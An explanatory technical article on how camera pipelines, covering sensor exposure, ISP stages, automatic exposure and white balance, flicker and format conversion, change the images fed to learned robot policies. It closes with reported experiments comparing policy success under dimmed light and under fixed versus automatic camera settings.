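# How Camera Settings, Replacement Cameras and Image-Pipeline Changes Affect Learned Robot Policies

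## What happens to an image between the sensor and the policy?

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and other readings, such as the angles of the arm's joints, into robot actions. Many policies come from imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot through a task, usually dozens of times or more, while software records the images and movements. The network then learns to reproduce the movements when it receives similar images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web. The VLA takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. According to Kadam's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the purpose is to apply knowledge from the web to physical control.

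Neural networks tend to become less reliable as their inputs become less like their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. New objects or a new kitchen can cause it, and so can changes in the robot's own equipment. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, starts from the fact that the robot running a policy often differs from the one that recorded the demonstrations. Even when the task stays the same, people bump and remount cameras, and gripper pads wear down.

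The policy's only view of the scene comes from its cameras. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) writes the relation as o = h(s, c), where s is the physical state of the scene and robot, c is the camera's parameters and o is the resulting image. The policy receives o, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position, but not s. The paper varies c by changing the camera's viewpoint, but c could also include the exposure time, colour settings and firmware version. Changing any of these can change the pixel values even when the scene is identical, and a single frame rarely contains enough information to identify the cause. For example, a darker image can result from a dimmer lamp, a darker object or a shorter exposure.

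The image pipeline is h spelled out: every step from the light reaching the sensor to the numbers entering the policy.

### From light to a raw image

A sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each of which converts light into charge. Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light for a frame, and gain is how much the camera then amplifies the signal. Analogue gain acts in the sensor, before it digitises the signal. Digital gain is plain multiplication afterwards. Leaving noise aside, a reading is roughly

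reading = min(W, K + g·t·L)

where L is the light falling on the pixel per second, t the exposure time, g the gain, K a small offset and W the highest value the sensor can output. Doubling t or g doubles the signal above the offset, until the reading hits W. The two are not interchangeable, though. A longer exposure collects more light but smears anything that moves, while a higher gain amplifies the noise too. Two frames can have the same average brightness and still differ in blur and grain.

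Photodiodes cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters, most often the Bayer pattern, which has two green filters, one red and one blue in every block of four. A raw image is the mosaic of readings before the image signal processor processes it. Even a raw image may already reflect adjustments made on the sensor, because some sensors, such as OmniVision's OV5647, have their own automatic exposure, white balance and black-level calibration (da Silva, da Silva and colleagues, 2023, *ISP Meets Deep Learning*).

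### Inside the image signal processor

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into a colour image. Its designers had human viewers in mind, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes, and much of its tuning is a matter of taste. In *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues add that the order of the stages varies and that many of the algorithms are proprietary. Two camera makers can tune the same ISP to produce visibly different pictures. The order below is typical, but a particular camera may not follow it.

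The first job is to remove the offset K, or black level, which a sensor outputs even in total darkness, and to rescale what is left to run from 0 to 1:

x = (reading − K) / (W − K)

Raspberry Pi's *Camera Algorithm and Tuning Guide* (2025), which documents an unusually open pipeline, gives 64 as a typical black level on a scale of 0 to 1023. If the ISP didn't subtract this level, a black object would come out at about 72 on the final scale of 0 to 255, because the later brightness encoding stretches dark values a great deal. Around the same point, the ISP also fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners of the frame, where the lens delivers less light.

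Denoising replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights that sum to 1. In the bilateral filter, a common choice, each weight is proportional to

exp(−d²/h²) · exp(−Δ²/m²)

where d is the distance between the two pixels, Δ the difference in their values, and h and m set how quickly the weight falls off. Nearby pixels of similar value count most, which smooths flat surfaces and leaves strong edges fairly intact. Faint texture goes with the noise. By default, Raspberry Pi's spatial filter mixes 75% of the smoothed value with 25% of the original, because complete denoising looks "plasticky". The Raspberry Pi 5 can also average each pixel with the previous output frame where the two look alike. The image then depends on a little of the past as well as on the present scene, and the first few frames after the camera starts get less of this smoothing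 than later ones.

Demosaicing fills in the two colours each pixel did not measure. A pixel under a red filter gets its green value from the green pixels around it, usually with weights that avoid averaging across an edge. Two-thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore interpolated.

White balance scales the red, green and blue channels so that grey surfaces look grey. Suppose a grey card under a warm lamp gives red 0.60, green 0.50 and blue 0.25. The ratios of red and blue to green are 1.2 and 0.5, so the ISP divides red by 1.2 and blue by 0.5, which makes all three channels 0.50. It divides the red and blue values of every other pixel by the same two numbers. With automatic white balance, the camera estimates these ratios from the image.

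Even a balanced image still has colours peculiar to one sensor, because filters differ between models. A colour-correction matrix, a 3×3 matrix, converts them to a standard. To find the matrix, engineers photograph a chart of precisely measured colours and fit the nine numbers that bring the camera's readings closest to the known values, as libcamera's *Camera Tuning Guide* explains (libcamera is an open-source camera system for Linux). One of Raspberry Pi's matrices, rounded, is:

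```
R' =  1.80 R − 0.74 G − 0.07 B
G' = −0.36 R + 1.83 G − 0.47 B
B' = −0.08 R − 0.56 G + 1.65 B
```

Each row of the unrounded matrix sums to 1, so greys pass through unchanged. Colours become more saturated, so a dull orange of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) becomes about (0.67, 0.28, 0.12).

Tone mapping compresses a wide range of scene brightness into the range an image can hold. A sensor may distinguish 1,024 to 16,384 levels, and an ordinary image has 256 per channel. The simplest version is a single curve for the whole picture, s = T(x), which never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), which tunes an ISP for object detection, builds such a curve from L straight pieces:

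T(x) = (1/P) Σ pᵢ · clip(Lx − i, 0, 1), for i = 0 to L − 1

Each pᵢ sets the slope of one piece of the curve, and dividing by their sum P keeps white unchanged. Local tone mapping adjusts each region according to its surroundings, so that detail stays visible in both deep shadows and bright windows of the same image.

Gamma encoding is one particular tone curve. Displays darken mid-tones by raising values to a power of about 2.2, and cameras apply the inverse beforehand:

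v = 255 · x^(1/2.2)

The gamma curve assigns more of an 8-bit image's 256 levels to dark tones, where human eyes notice small steps. On some hardware the curve can't be changed. For example, the ISP described in STMicroelectronics' *How to tune ISP using the STM32 ISP IQTune* has a fixed exponent of 2.2.

The ISP usually sharpens the image late in the pipeline. In the classic method, unsharp masking, it blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate fine detail, and adds κ times that detail back, giving u + κ(u − Gu), where u is the image and Gu its blurred copy. If an edge separates greys of 100 and 160, and blurring changes the pixels on either side to 110 and 150, then sharpening with κ = 1 produces 90 and 170. The edge gains a dark rim and a bright rim that do not exist on the object.

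### What doubling the exposure does

If the pipeline's only tone curve is a gamma of 2.2, doubling the exposure time multiplies the encoded value by 2^(1/2.2), about 1.37, so a grey object at 118 comes out at about 162. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, measured an average grey value of 161.6 from a wrist camera in a normally lit room and 130.4 in a dim one. The second value is 19% lower on the encoded scale, but with the same gamma it corresponds to about 38% less light in the image.

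According to Raspberry Pi, cameras rarely use the pure 2.2 gamma curve in practice because it makes pictures look washed out. With the simple example curve in its guide, doubling the exposure raises a pixel value of 118 to about 179. Predicting how a change in exposure will alter pixel values therefore requires knowing the camera's tone curve, which most camera makers do not publish.

Bright patches behave differently because pixel values can't exceed 255. With the pure curve, doubling the exposure clips everything above 186 to that maximum. A white label at 230 on a light-grey box at 200 should rise to 315, and the box to 274, but both become 255 and the label can no longer be distinguished from the box. Colours shift before all three channels clip. An orange ball at (230, 150, 90) becomes (255, 206, 123), which is yellower, because red has clipped while green and blue keep rising. This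 shift could plausibly cause errors in a policy that picks objects by colour sooner than the extra brightness would.

### From the ISP to the network

The camera or the computer may then scale the image, computing each output pixel as a weighted average of input pixels, and may compress it, typically as JPEG or video, which discards fine detail to save space. Live and recorded images can differ at this stage. In Cowling's set-up, video compression removed most of the sensor's grain from the recordings, while the policies received uncompressed frames during rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task). A policy trained on such recordings therefore learns from cleaner images than it receives in use.

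Format conversion is often overlooked, but errors in it can change an image's contrast and colours. USB cameras commonly send either JPEG frames or a brightness channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, plus two colour-difference channels, often at half the horizontal resolution. Software on the computer converts these back to red, green and blue, and must use the same scale as the camera, either 0 to 255 or 16 to 235. If it treats a 16-to-235 image as 0-to-255, black stays at 16 and white at 235, so the picture looks faded. Channel order can also cause errors. OpenCV, a widely used vision library, puts blue first, so code that expects red first will swap the two.

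Last comes the policy's own preprocessing, which crops or resizes the image and normalises the numbers. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019), in *ISP4ML*, fed their image classifiers pictures of 224×224 pixels with mean and variance normalisation, and the usual formula is

z = (v/255 − μ) / σ

If μ and σ are constants, as they are in many networks, normalisation does not cancel a change in brightness. With the usual red-channel values from the ImageNet photo collection (μ = 0.485, σ = 0.229), the grey object at 118 enters the network as −0.10, and the same object at 162 enters as +0.66. Computing μ and σ from each image would remove much of that difference, but each pixel's normalised value would then depend on the rest of the image.

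### Which component controls which step

What can alter a step depends on where it runs. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Step | What usually controls it | Events that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time, analogue gain | Sensor, on orders from firmware, driver or camera software | New lighting under automatic control; a settings reset; a firmware update |
| White balance | ISP, with automatic or fixed scaling | The same, plus a new colour calibration |
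| Black level, denoising, demosaicing | ISP, with values from firmware or a tuning file | Firmware or tuning-file update; replacement camera |
| Colour matrix, tone mapping, gamma, sharpening | ISP, with values from firmware or a tuning file; sometimes user settings | The same, plus a vendor tool that writes new settings |
| Scaling and compression | Camera firmware or recording software | A different requested resolution, format or codec |
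| Format conversion | Driver or video library | Driver, library or operating-system update |
| Cropping, resizing, normalisation | Policy code | Any edit to the training or deployment code |

The ISP can be in different places. A USB webcam has one inside, so most of the processing is done before the image leaves the camera, and the computer can adjust only the settings the camera makes available. For one Logitech webcam, Apache's *logitech hd pro 920* lists controls including exposure time, gain, white balance, contrast, saturation and sharpness. It does not list demosaicing, denoising or the colour matrix, so the firmware handles these. Vendors can add their own controls, some of which the Linux driver translates into standard ones, according to Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux USB Video Class (UVC) driver*.

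Raspberry Pi's arrangement is nearly the reverse, with the camera board sending raw images to an ISP in the computer. The control software reads its values from a text file, and each kind of camera has its own file. Adding "x." before the name of the white-balance algorithm in that file turns the algorithm off, and the software silently ignores it. In a third arrangement, the library described in Aptina's *ColorPipe User Guide* needs no ISP chip. It performs demosaicing, colour correction and gamma in ordinary software on the host computer, so an update to a vendor's program could change all three.

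Software and firmware process even the camera settings that a user chooses. Raspberry Pi's software converts an exposure time in microseconds into a number of pixel lines, and a gain into a sensor-specific code. Intel's *realsense d400 series spec update*, which lists known faults in a family of depth cameras common on robots, includes one in which the colour camera might not have the right exposure at 60 frames per second. New firmware fixed the fault, and installing it could have changed a robot's images even if its configuration files stayed the same.

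### Global and local changes, and what can be undone

Gain, white balance, the colour matrix and a single tone curve are global: they apply the same rule to every pixel, and a few reference patches can be enough to work out that rule. Local tone mapping, sharpening and denoising are local, so a pixel's value depends on its neighbours. For example, a red ball can come out lighter on a dark tray than on a white one under the same lamp, and no single colour adjustment will make the two images match. Corner brightening is between the two because it depends on a pixel's position but hardly on its surroundings.

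Raspberry Pi's contrast stage applies one curve to the whole frame, but by default it adjusts that curve slightly according to how many dark and bright pixels the frame contains. A black gripper moving into view can therefore, in principle, change how grey the table behind it appears.

Some steps have an exact mathematical inverse, such as dividing by a gain, inverting a 3×3 matrix, or raising a value to the power of 2.2. Rounding to 256 levels still loses a little precision each time, which matters most in the shadows and after large corrections. Clipping has no inverse, so dividing the overexposed label and box by 1.37 gives 186 for both and does not restore the edge between them. The colour matrix can also cause clipping by producing negative values. For example, a strong green of (0.10, 0.50, 0.10) gives a red value of about −0.20, which the ISP has to set to zero. Denoising, downscaling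 and lossy compression also permanently discard detail.

Demosaicing is a milder case. To get raw images from ordinary photographs, Hansen and colleagues ran an approximate ISP backwards. They reversed the demosaicing step by discarding two of the three colour values at each pixel, which had mostly been interpolated.

They also list white balance and tone mapping, along with denoising, among the steps that nobody can invert perfectly. White balance is only a multiplication, but the camera works out the multipliers from the original readings, and the finished picture does not include them. Raspberry Pi's software attaches the exposure, gain and estimated colour temperature to every frame as it passes through, so the information exists briefly. If the recording software saves the multipliers with the frame, dividing by them undoes white balance, except where values clipped. Anyone who has only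 the video has to estimate them.

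## How do automatic exposure and white balance alter the image while a robot works?

Automatic exposure is a control loop in which the camera measures the brightness of its latest image, compares it with a target, and adjusts exposure time and gain for the next images. Automatic white balance adjusts colour in much the same way. Both are meant to compensate for changes in lighting, but neither can reliably distinguish a brighter lamp from a whiter object. They therefore also react when the contents of the image change under constant lighting, as they do whenever the robot's arm moves.

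### The exposure loop

Raspberry Pi documents its loop in detail. The ISP divides the image into regions, 16×16 of them on a Raspberry Pi 5, and computes the average brightness Yᵢ of each. Each region has a weight wᵢ from 0 (ignored) to 15, so engineers can make the centre count for more than the edges. The overall brightness is the weighted mean:

Y = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The software measures Y before gamma encoding, so halving the exposure halves Y, as long as nothing has clipped. If E is the current exposure time multiplied by the gain, the exposure that would hit the target is therefore

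E_new = E · Y_target / Y

Setting exposure from mean brightness alone works badly for some scenes, such as a sheet of white paper, which would come out dull grey. The software therefore also checks the histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness level. One of the guide's example rules requires the brightest 2% of pixels to average at least 0.5 on a linear scale of 0 to 1, which brightens paper and snow. Another keeps that average at or below 0.8 to prevent clipping. The rules average a slice of the histogram because a single point on it, such as the median, can change abruptly. In a picture of a newspaper page, the median pixel is either black or white, and one extra white pixel can flip it, so an exposure based on the median would sometimes oscillate violently.

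The software then smooths the change over several frames, at a default speed of 0.2. If this means that each frame closes a fifth of the remaining gap, exposure gets about 90% of the way to its target in 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second.

Finally, the software splits the total between exposure time and gain, using two lists in the tuning file. If the lists allow exposure times of up to 10 and then 30 ms, and gains of up to 2 and then 6, the software reaches a total of 40 by raising the time to 10 ms, then the gain to 2, then the time to 20 ms. Each total has exactly one such pair of time and gain, so a change in brightness can also change how blurred or grainy the picture is. Basler's *Tuning of camera images*, a guide to stereo cameras for robots, describes a simpler rule in which the camera raises the exposure time to a maximum, 18 ms by default on one model, and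 then raises the gain.

### A white object on a grey table

Suppose a table that reflects 20% of the light fills the view, and the auto-exposure loop has settled with the table at a pixel value of 118. Someone then puts down a white object that reflects 80% of the light and covers a quarter of the picture. The mean reflectance rises to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. To bring the mean back to its target, the loop cuts the exposure to 0.2/0.35, or 57%, of its earlier value. With a gamma of 2.2, the table's pixel value falls by about 22%, to 91, although the light on the table has not changed.

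The table below repeats the calculation for other objects, assuming equal weights and no histogram rules.

| In view | Mean reflectance | Exposure | Pixel value of table | Pixel value of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 0.20 | 100% | 118 | – |
| White object, 1/16 of the view | 0.24 | 84% | 109 | 205 |
| White object, 1/4 | 0.35 | 57% | 91 | 172 |
| White object, 1/2 | 0.50 | 40% | 78 | 146 |
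| Black object (reflects 5%), 1/4 | 0.16 | 123% | 130 | 69 |

With locked settings, the table would stay at 118 in every row and the white object at 222. Under automatic control, the object first appears at 222, then darkens over the next third of a second.

Other metering choices can make the swing larger. If the white object sits in the centre and the central regions carry half the total weight, it affects the exposure as much as an object filling half the view would, and the table's pixel value drops to 78. The rule for paper and snow would brighten a perfectly uniform table to 0.5 on the linear scale, or a pixel value of 186. When the white object appeared, it would satisfy the rule by itself, and the table would fall to 99. Few real scenes are that uniform, and a few bright reflections would make this swing much smaller.

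In *Setting D405 Camera Exposure in Python*, the user Kvuong described a RealSense depth camera that adjusted its exposure when a piece of paper filled much of its view, and asked how to prevent this.

### White balance

Without white balance, the colours a camera records change with the room light. Zivid's *Color Inconsistency (changing Ambient Light)* shows this happening with one of the company's cameras, even though its capture settings stay the same. To correct the colours, a camera has to estimate the colour of the light from an image that mixes it with the colours of the surfaces.

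The oldest approach to automatic white balance is the grey-world assumption that the colours in a scene average to grey. If the red average is higher than the green, the algorithm scales red down, on the assumption that the lamp caused the excess. Practical versions leave out uninformative parts of the image. For example, a libcamera implementation (2021) ignores zones that are too dark or saturated.

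The assumption fails when a large object has a strong colour. Under neutral light, the grey table has linear readings of 0.2 in all three channels. If a red object with readings of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) covers a quarter of the view, the average becomes 0.30 for red and 0.175 for green and blue, so the algorithm multiplies red by 0.175/0.30, or 0.58. If the exposure stays the same, the table's pixel values go from (118, 118, 118) to (92, 118, 118), which is a cyan cast, and the object fades from (194, 86, 86) to (152, 86, 86). The colour-correction matrix then strengthens the cast. Raspberry Pi's example matrix would lower the table's red value to about 60.

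Raspberry Pi uses grey world only as a fallback for uncalibrated cameras. Its main method is Bayesian, and begins with a feasible set of light colours. Engineers photograph a grey target under various lamps and in daylight, and record the ratios r = R/G and b = B/G for each light. These points form a curve from warm indoor light to bluish daylight. When the camera is running, the ISP averages the colours in each of 192 regions, and the software tries out lights along the curve. For each one, it calculates how far from grey a region would be after correction:

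Δr = (R/G)/r − 1 and Δb = (B/G)/b − 1

It then picks the light with the highest score:

score = L − Σ min(Δr² + Δb², 0.15)

The sum runs over the regions. L is the logarithm of the light's prior probability, which depends on the scene's apparent brightness. Daylight usually gets a higher prior in very bright scenes, and indoor lamps in dimmer ones. A final search allows small departures from the curve, because the color of fluorescent light often lies slightly off it.

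The cap of 0.15 limits the influence of strong colours. In the example, the red object fills about 48 of the 192 regions. Each of these red regions gets the full 0.15 penalty under any plausible light, so the 144 grey regions determine the result and the table should stay grey.

The guide acknowledges a weakness with large objects of a single colour other than grey. The formula treats each region as independent evidence, even when a hundred of them show the same tabletop. Under this formula, pale wood is probably a bigger problem than a bright red block. Pale wood under white light looks much like a grey surface under a warm lamp, so its error can stay below the cap and a light on the curve can account for its colour. If wood fills the view, the software may wrongly assume a warm lamp, and its correction would make the wood greyer and give a grey gripper a bluish tint.

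Exposure changes can also affect colour. The software estimates the light level from the image's brightness and the exposure settings. The white object in the earlier example would raise that estimate by up to 75%, which could shift the white-balance priors towards daylight.

White balance reacts more slowly than exposure. By default the software recalculates it every 10 frames. If it closes 5% of the remaining gap per frame, it takes about 45 frames to close 90% of the original gap, or 1.5 seconds at 30 frames per second. A tint can therefore linger after the object that caused it has left the camera's view.

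A patch to libcamera's *ipa* (2026), the part of the library that contains these algorithms, added a neural network that estimates the light's colour from the same kind of image statistics. According to signag's *Automatic White Balance with Neural Networks*, users have to activate the network in the tuning file, and it then overrides the white-balance settings in the camera controls. Anyone who fixed the white balance through those controls would need to check that it is still fixed.

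*What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) simulated wrong white balance on photographs and found that the accuracy of neural network image classifiers fell by about 10% in most cases. That figure does not apply directly to robot policies, because controlling a robot is a different task from classifying images.

### When the robot's own movement changes the settings

In the notation o = h(s, c), where s is the physical scene and c the camera's parameters, automatic control makes c change from frame to frame:

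oₜ = h(sₜ, cₜ)
aₜ = π(oₜ)
cₜ₊₁ = k(cₜ, oₜ)

When the policy moves the arm, it changes what the camera sees. The camera's control software then adjusts the settings, which changes the policy's next input. This feedback is strongest with a wrist camera, because halving the distance to an object roughly quadruples its share of the picture. As the gripper descends from 20 to 10 cm above a white mug, the mug might grow from a sixteenth of the view to a quarter, and automatic exposure would lower the brightness of the table behind it from 109 to 91.

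The image then depends on the arm's recent movement as well as its position. Just after the arm swings away from the white mug, the table still looks too dark in the image, and it takes about a second to return to a brightness of 118. In *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in a RealSense D455, whose automatic exposure depended on the gain set for the previous frame, so brightness jittered. They averaged four or five shots of each scene, each taken after a different starting gain, which a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second has no time to do.

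No published study appears to have measured how much this feedback changes a policy's success rate, so we can only infer its practical importance. Cowling ran both cameras on automatic exposure but had no locked-exposure condition for comparison, and the brightness of an episode also depended on where the arm was. Han and colleagues found that software for estimating an object's position and orientation was sensitive to exposure and gain, even with one object on a clean background.

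The feedback is probably harmless in many cases. If the demonstrations were recorded with the same automatic settings, they contain the same swings, and the policy has learned to act despite them. Trouble seems more likely when conditions differ from those in the demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration used a white mug, so that the table's brightness was always about 91 just before the grasp. With a black mug of the same size, it would be 130. Swapping the mug would then change almost every pixel, whereas with locked settings only the mug's own pixels would change. A policy that moves the arm faster or more slowly than the demonstrator did could also encounter unfamiliar combinations of arm position and brightness.

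Basler offers an auto-exposure mode that uses only images taken while a pattern projector is on, so the exposure need not adapt to a robot passing through the view between measurements. Users can also restrict metering to a rectangle around the workspace. A fixed rectangle works less well if the tools move, so the patent *Auto exposure of a camera in a surgical robot* proposes a metering region that follows the instrument tips, using positions already available from the robot. This would keep a bright reflection elsewhere from making the working area too dim, but the exposure would depend even more directly on the robot's movements.

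### Blur, noise and frame rate

In dim light, automatic exposure has to lengthen the exposure, raise the gain or do both. A longer exposure increases motion blur. If a wrist camera with a focal length of 600 pixels moves sideways at 0.2 m/s, 0.3 m from the table, the picture shifts by 600 × 0.2/0.3 = 400 pixels per second. A 5 ms exposure then smears details over 2 pixels, and an 18 ms exposure smears them over about 7. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which presents a wearable device for recording manipulation data, lists motion blur and underexposure among the common failures its software detects. The device warns the operator by voice so that they can redo the recording immediately.

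Raising the gain avoids the blur but doesn't replace the missing light. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly, by about √N for a reading of N photons, so a reading of 1,000 photons varies by about 3%. If the pixel collects only 250, quadrupling the gain restores the brightness, but the variation is about 6%. Raspberry Pi's camera software also adjusts its denoising to the gain, so faint texture such as wood grain may disappear as the light fades.

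Exposure time also limits the frame rate, because a camera can't finish a 50 ms exposure 30 times a second. TechNexion's *Frame Rate Drops in Low Light* explains that some cameras lower the frame rate to preserve picture quality. A user in *Enforce fixed frame rate with webcam* saw a Logitech C920's frame rate fall from 30 to 24 frames per second, and then lower, as the scene got darker. On a robot with several cameras, the rates can differ. Porter, a user of ModalAI's VOXL cameras, reported that cameras facing darker areas ran more slowly than those facing brighter ones. A policy designed for synchronised images would then receive a newer frame from one camera than from another. libcamera developers proposed a patch that limits exposure time by default, aiming for 30, 15 or 10 frames per second, because their algorithm could otherwise set very long exposures.

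Automatic exposure can cause dropped frames for reasons other than dim light. In *62% frame drops with auto-exposure enabled on 4x ZED X (GMSL2)*, a user carried four stereo cameras through a house and lost 62% of the frames with automatic exposure, and none with locked exposure. The longest gap was 700 ms. Stereolabs, which makes the cameras, traced the losses to exposure and motion-sensor control messages that disrupted image capture. A new driver fixed the problem.

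### Mains flicker

Many lamps pulse at twice the mains frequency, or 100 times a second in Europe and 120 in North America. An exposure of exactly 10 ms, or a multiple of it, captures whole pulses of a European lamp, so every frame receives the same amount of light. Other exposure times capture part of a pulse, so brightness varies from frame to frame. On sensors that read one row after another, light and dark bands can also appear across the picture.

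If the lamp's output varies as a sine wave, the share of that variation that reaches the image is

|sin(πft) / (πft)|

where f is the number of pulses per second and t the exposure time. At 100 pulses per second, the share is zero at 10 ms and about 98% at 1 ms. Automatic exposure can move a camera from a safe value to an unsafe one. If the white object makes the camera cut its exposure from 10 to 5.7 ms, more than half of the lamp's variation gets through. Raspberry Pi's software can avoid exposure times that cause flicker, but someone has to enter the period of the lighting. A wrong entry defeats the purpose. Cowling's front camera was set for 60 Hz on a 50 Hz supply, and an exposure of 8.3 ms, which suits 60 Hz, would let about 19% of the variation through.

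### The first frames, and what was in view at power-up

When a camera starts, its control software has no earlier measurements to use. The white-balance code from libcamera (2024) for Arm's Mali-C55 ISP leaves red and blue unmodified in the first frame, then adapts at full speed for a few frames. Raspberry Pi turns off the usual smoothing for the first 10 frames and recommends that applications discard the first 6 while exposure settles and the first 3 for white balance. When Nigam reported occasional overexposed images in *D457 Autoexposure leading to overexposed frames*, RealSense support advised skipping the first several frames because they can be wrong. A policy that acts on the first frame could start its rollout from an image unlike any in its training data.

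The scene at start-up can also have a lasting effect on the image. Greg, in *Fixed sensor settings*, used an OpenMV camera, a small programmable vision board, to inspect mostly white objects in a black holder. The program set fixed values for exposure, gain and white balance, and measured a small white patch that was always in view. The patch read about 150 if the holder was empty at power-up and about 120 if it contained an object. The difference was repeatable and did not look like drift.

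Nobody in the discussion established the cause. The change was in the direction automatic exposure would produce, since it darkens the picture when a white object is in view. The program let the camera run for 20 frames before switching the automatic functions off, so a value chosen during those frames may have stayed in effect. Greg similarly suspected an automatic set-up step that the fixed values did not overwrite.

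Some cameras offer one-off adjustment. FLIR's *Auto Algorithm Control* describes a white-balance setting called "Once" alongside the continuous one. With such a setting, the colours for a whole session can depend on whether the arm, a red box or a bare table was in view when the adjustment ran.

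## What happened when policies were tested under automatic and fixed camera settings?

Three experiments address this question directly. In one, the experimenter dimmed the room while the robot's cameras adjusted themselves. In another, the same policies ran with both fixed and automatic settings. In the third, software darkened the images after they left the camera. All three were side experiments in larger projects, and none included enough real rollouts to detect a modest effect.

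### Dimming the room

Cowling used an SO-101, a low-cost tabletop arm, with one camera fixed in front of it and another on its wrist. The task was to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. Four policies learned the task from the same 50 demonstrations. ACT predicts a short sequence of movements at a time, and Diffusion Policy produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are VLAs.

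Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit office (lux measures the light falling on a surface). On 5 November 2026, each policy made one attempt from each of ten ball positions, at an average of 519 lux. The next day Cowling switched off the lamps, screened the windows and repeated the test at 45 lux, 11.5 times less light.

The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. ACT fell from 5 successes to 4 and SmolVLA from 2 to 1, while Diffusion Policy rose from 6 to 7 and π0.5 stayed at 7. The overall change is −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −23 to +19. A collapse in the success rate is therefore unlikely, but a meaningful loss is still possible. Cowling's Bayesian estimate puts the probability of an average loss of at least 20 points at 2.4%, and of at least 10 points at 19%.

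The recorded video suggests why so little changed. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure and white balance, and their images hardly darkened:

| Average over rollouts | Training | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera, brightness (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
| Front camera, colour saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Wrist camera, brightness (0–255) | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
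| Wrist camera, contrast | 40.3 | 34.3 | 31.6 |

The light reaching the front camera fell 10.7-fold. With locked settings and a gamma of 2.2, every pixel value would have fallen to 10.7^(−1/2.2), or 34%, of its earlier value, and the average would have dropped from 161 to about 55. The actual average was 156, 3% lower than in normal light. For the wrist camera, the same calculation gives an average of about 56, but the actual average was 130, 19% lower than in normal light. On a logarithmic scale, the front camera made up for about 97% of the lost light and the wrist camera for about 80%.

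So the policies never received the dark images that the lux readings suggest, and their steady success rate is not evidence that they would work on such images. The clearest example is Diffusion Policy, which did slightly better in the dim room. Its vision network was trained from scratch on only the 50 demonstrations, all at one light level, so it is unlikely to have learned to tolerate a two-thirds drop in pixel values.

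The compensation had few visible side effects. Once Cowling allowed for the lower brightness, the wrist images were as sharp as before, with no sign of extra motion blur. Repeated frames, a sign of a falling frame rate, rose only from 10% to 13% on the front camera and from 7.5% to 9.4% on the wrist camera. Halving the frame rate would have produced about 50% repeated frames. The compressed recordings can't show whether noise increased.

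The normal-light session was also an imperfect baseline. Its light level matched training, but its front images were 47% more saturated than the training images. The dim-light images were close to the training images in colour. If the stronger colours caused a few failures in normal light, they could have hidden a small drop in success from the dimming.

In dim light, rollouts whose front images were brighter on average succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.40). Cowling does not treat this as an effect of lighting, because average brightness also depends on where the arm was and how long the attempt lasted, and the correlation was weaker within each policy. Cowling suggests using the brightness of the first frame instead.

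The test had no locked-exposure condition, so the role of automatic exposure is inferred from the images and the settings. The inference is strong, because little else could have kept the front image so bright. Cowling also read the settings only after the dim-light rollouts. Both cameras were then in a mode that lets the frame rate fall in poor light. Their drivers turn that mode off by default, so something had changed the settings at an unknown time.

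Other differences are harder to separate from the dimming. The two conditions were tested on different days, and the dim light came from screened windows rather than lamps, so its colour and direction changed too. One person placed the ball and judged every attempt, and knew which lighting condition was in use. SmolVLA succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts in normal light, so its success count could not fall much further.

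### Switching between fixed and automatic settings

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LEGS*, changed the camera mode on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a RealSense D435 camera on its head. The robot had to walk to a table, pick up an orange, turn, walk to a lower table, squat and place the orange on a plate. The team tested three VLAs: ψ0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. The training images came from a simulator whose colours they had matched to the real camera, with its exposure fixed at 10 ms and its white balance at 3000 K.

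In the main experiment, these policies ran with the fixed settings, while the policies they were compared with ran with automatic ones. To rule out the camera mode as the reason for the better results, the team reran the same trained networks with automatic exposure and white balance. They tested policies trained on 200 simulated demonstrations and others trained on the first 50 of these, with 20 rollouts in each case.

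| Model | 200 demos, fixed | 200 demos, automatic | 50 demos, fixed | 50 demos, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ0 | 9/20 | 8/20 | 5/20 | 5/20 |
| π0.5 | 3/20 | 1/20 | 2/20 | 1/20 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 11/20 | 9/20 | 10/20 | 8/20 |
| All | 23/60 | 18/60 | 17/60 | 14/60 |

With 200 demonstrations, policies succeeded in 18 of 60 rollouts under automatic settings and 23 of 60 under fixed settings. If the camera mode made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Automatic settings did worse in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. That consistency hints that they slightly reduce success, but chance could also easily produce the difference over all rollouts, which was 32/120 under automatic settings against 40/120 under fixed settings.

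The fixed-settings results show how much success rates can vary by chance. The first 30 of the 60 rollouts, from the main experiment, gave 13 successes, and the 30 that the team added later gave 10. These two batches used the same networks and settings, yet their success rates differed by 10 percentage points, more than the 8-point gap between fixed and automatic settings.

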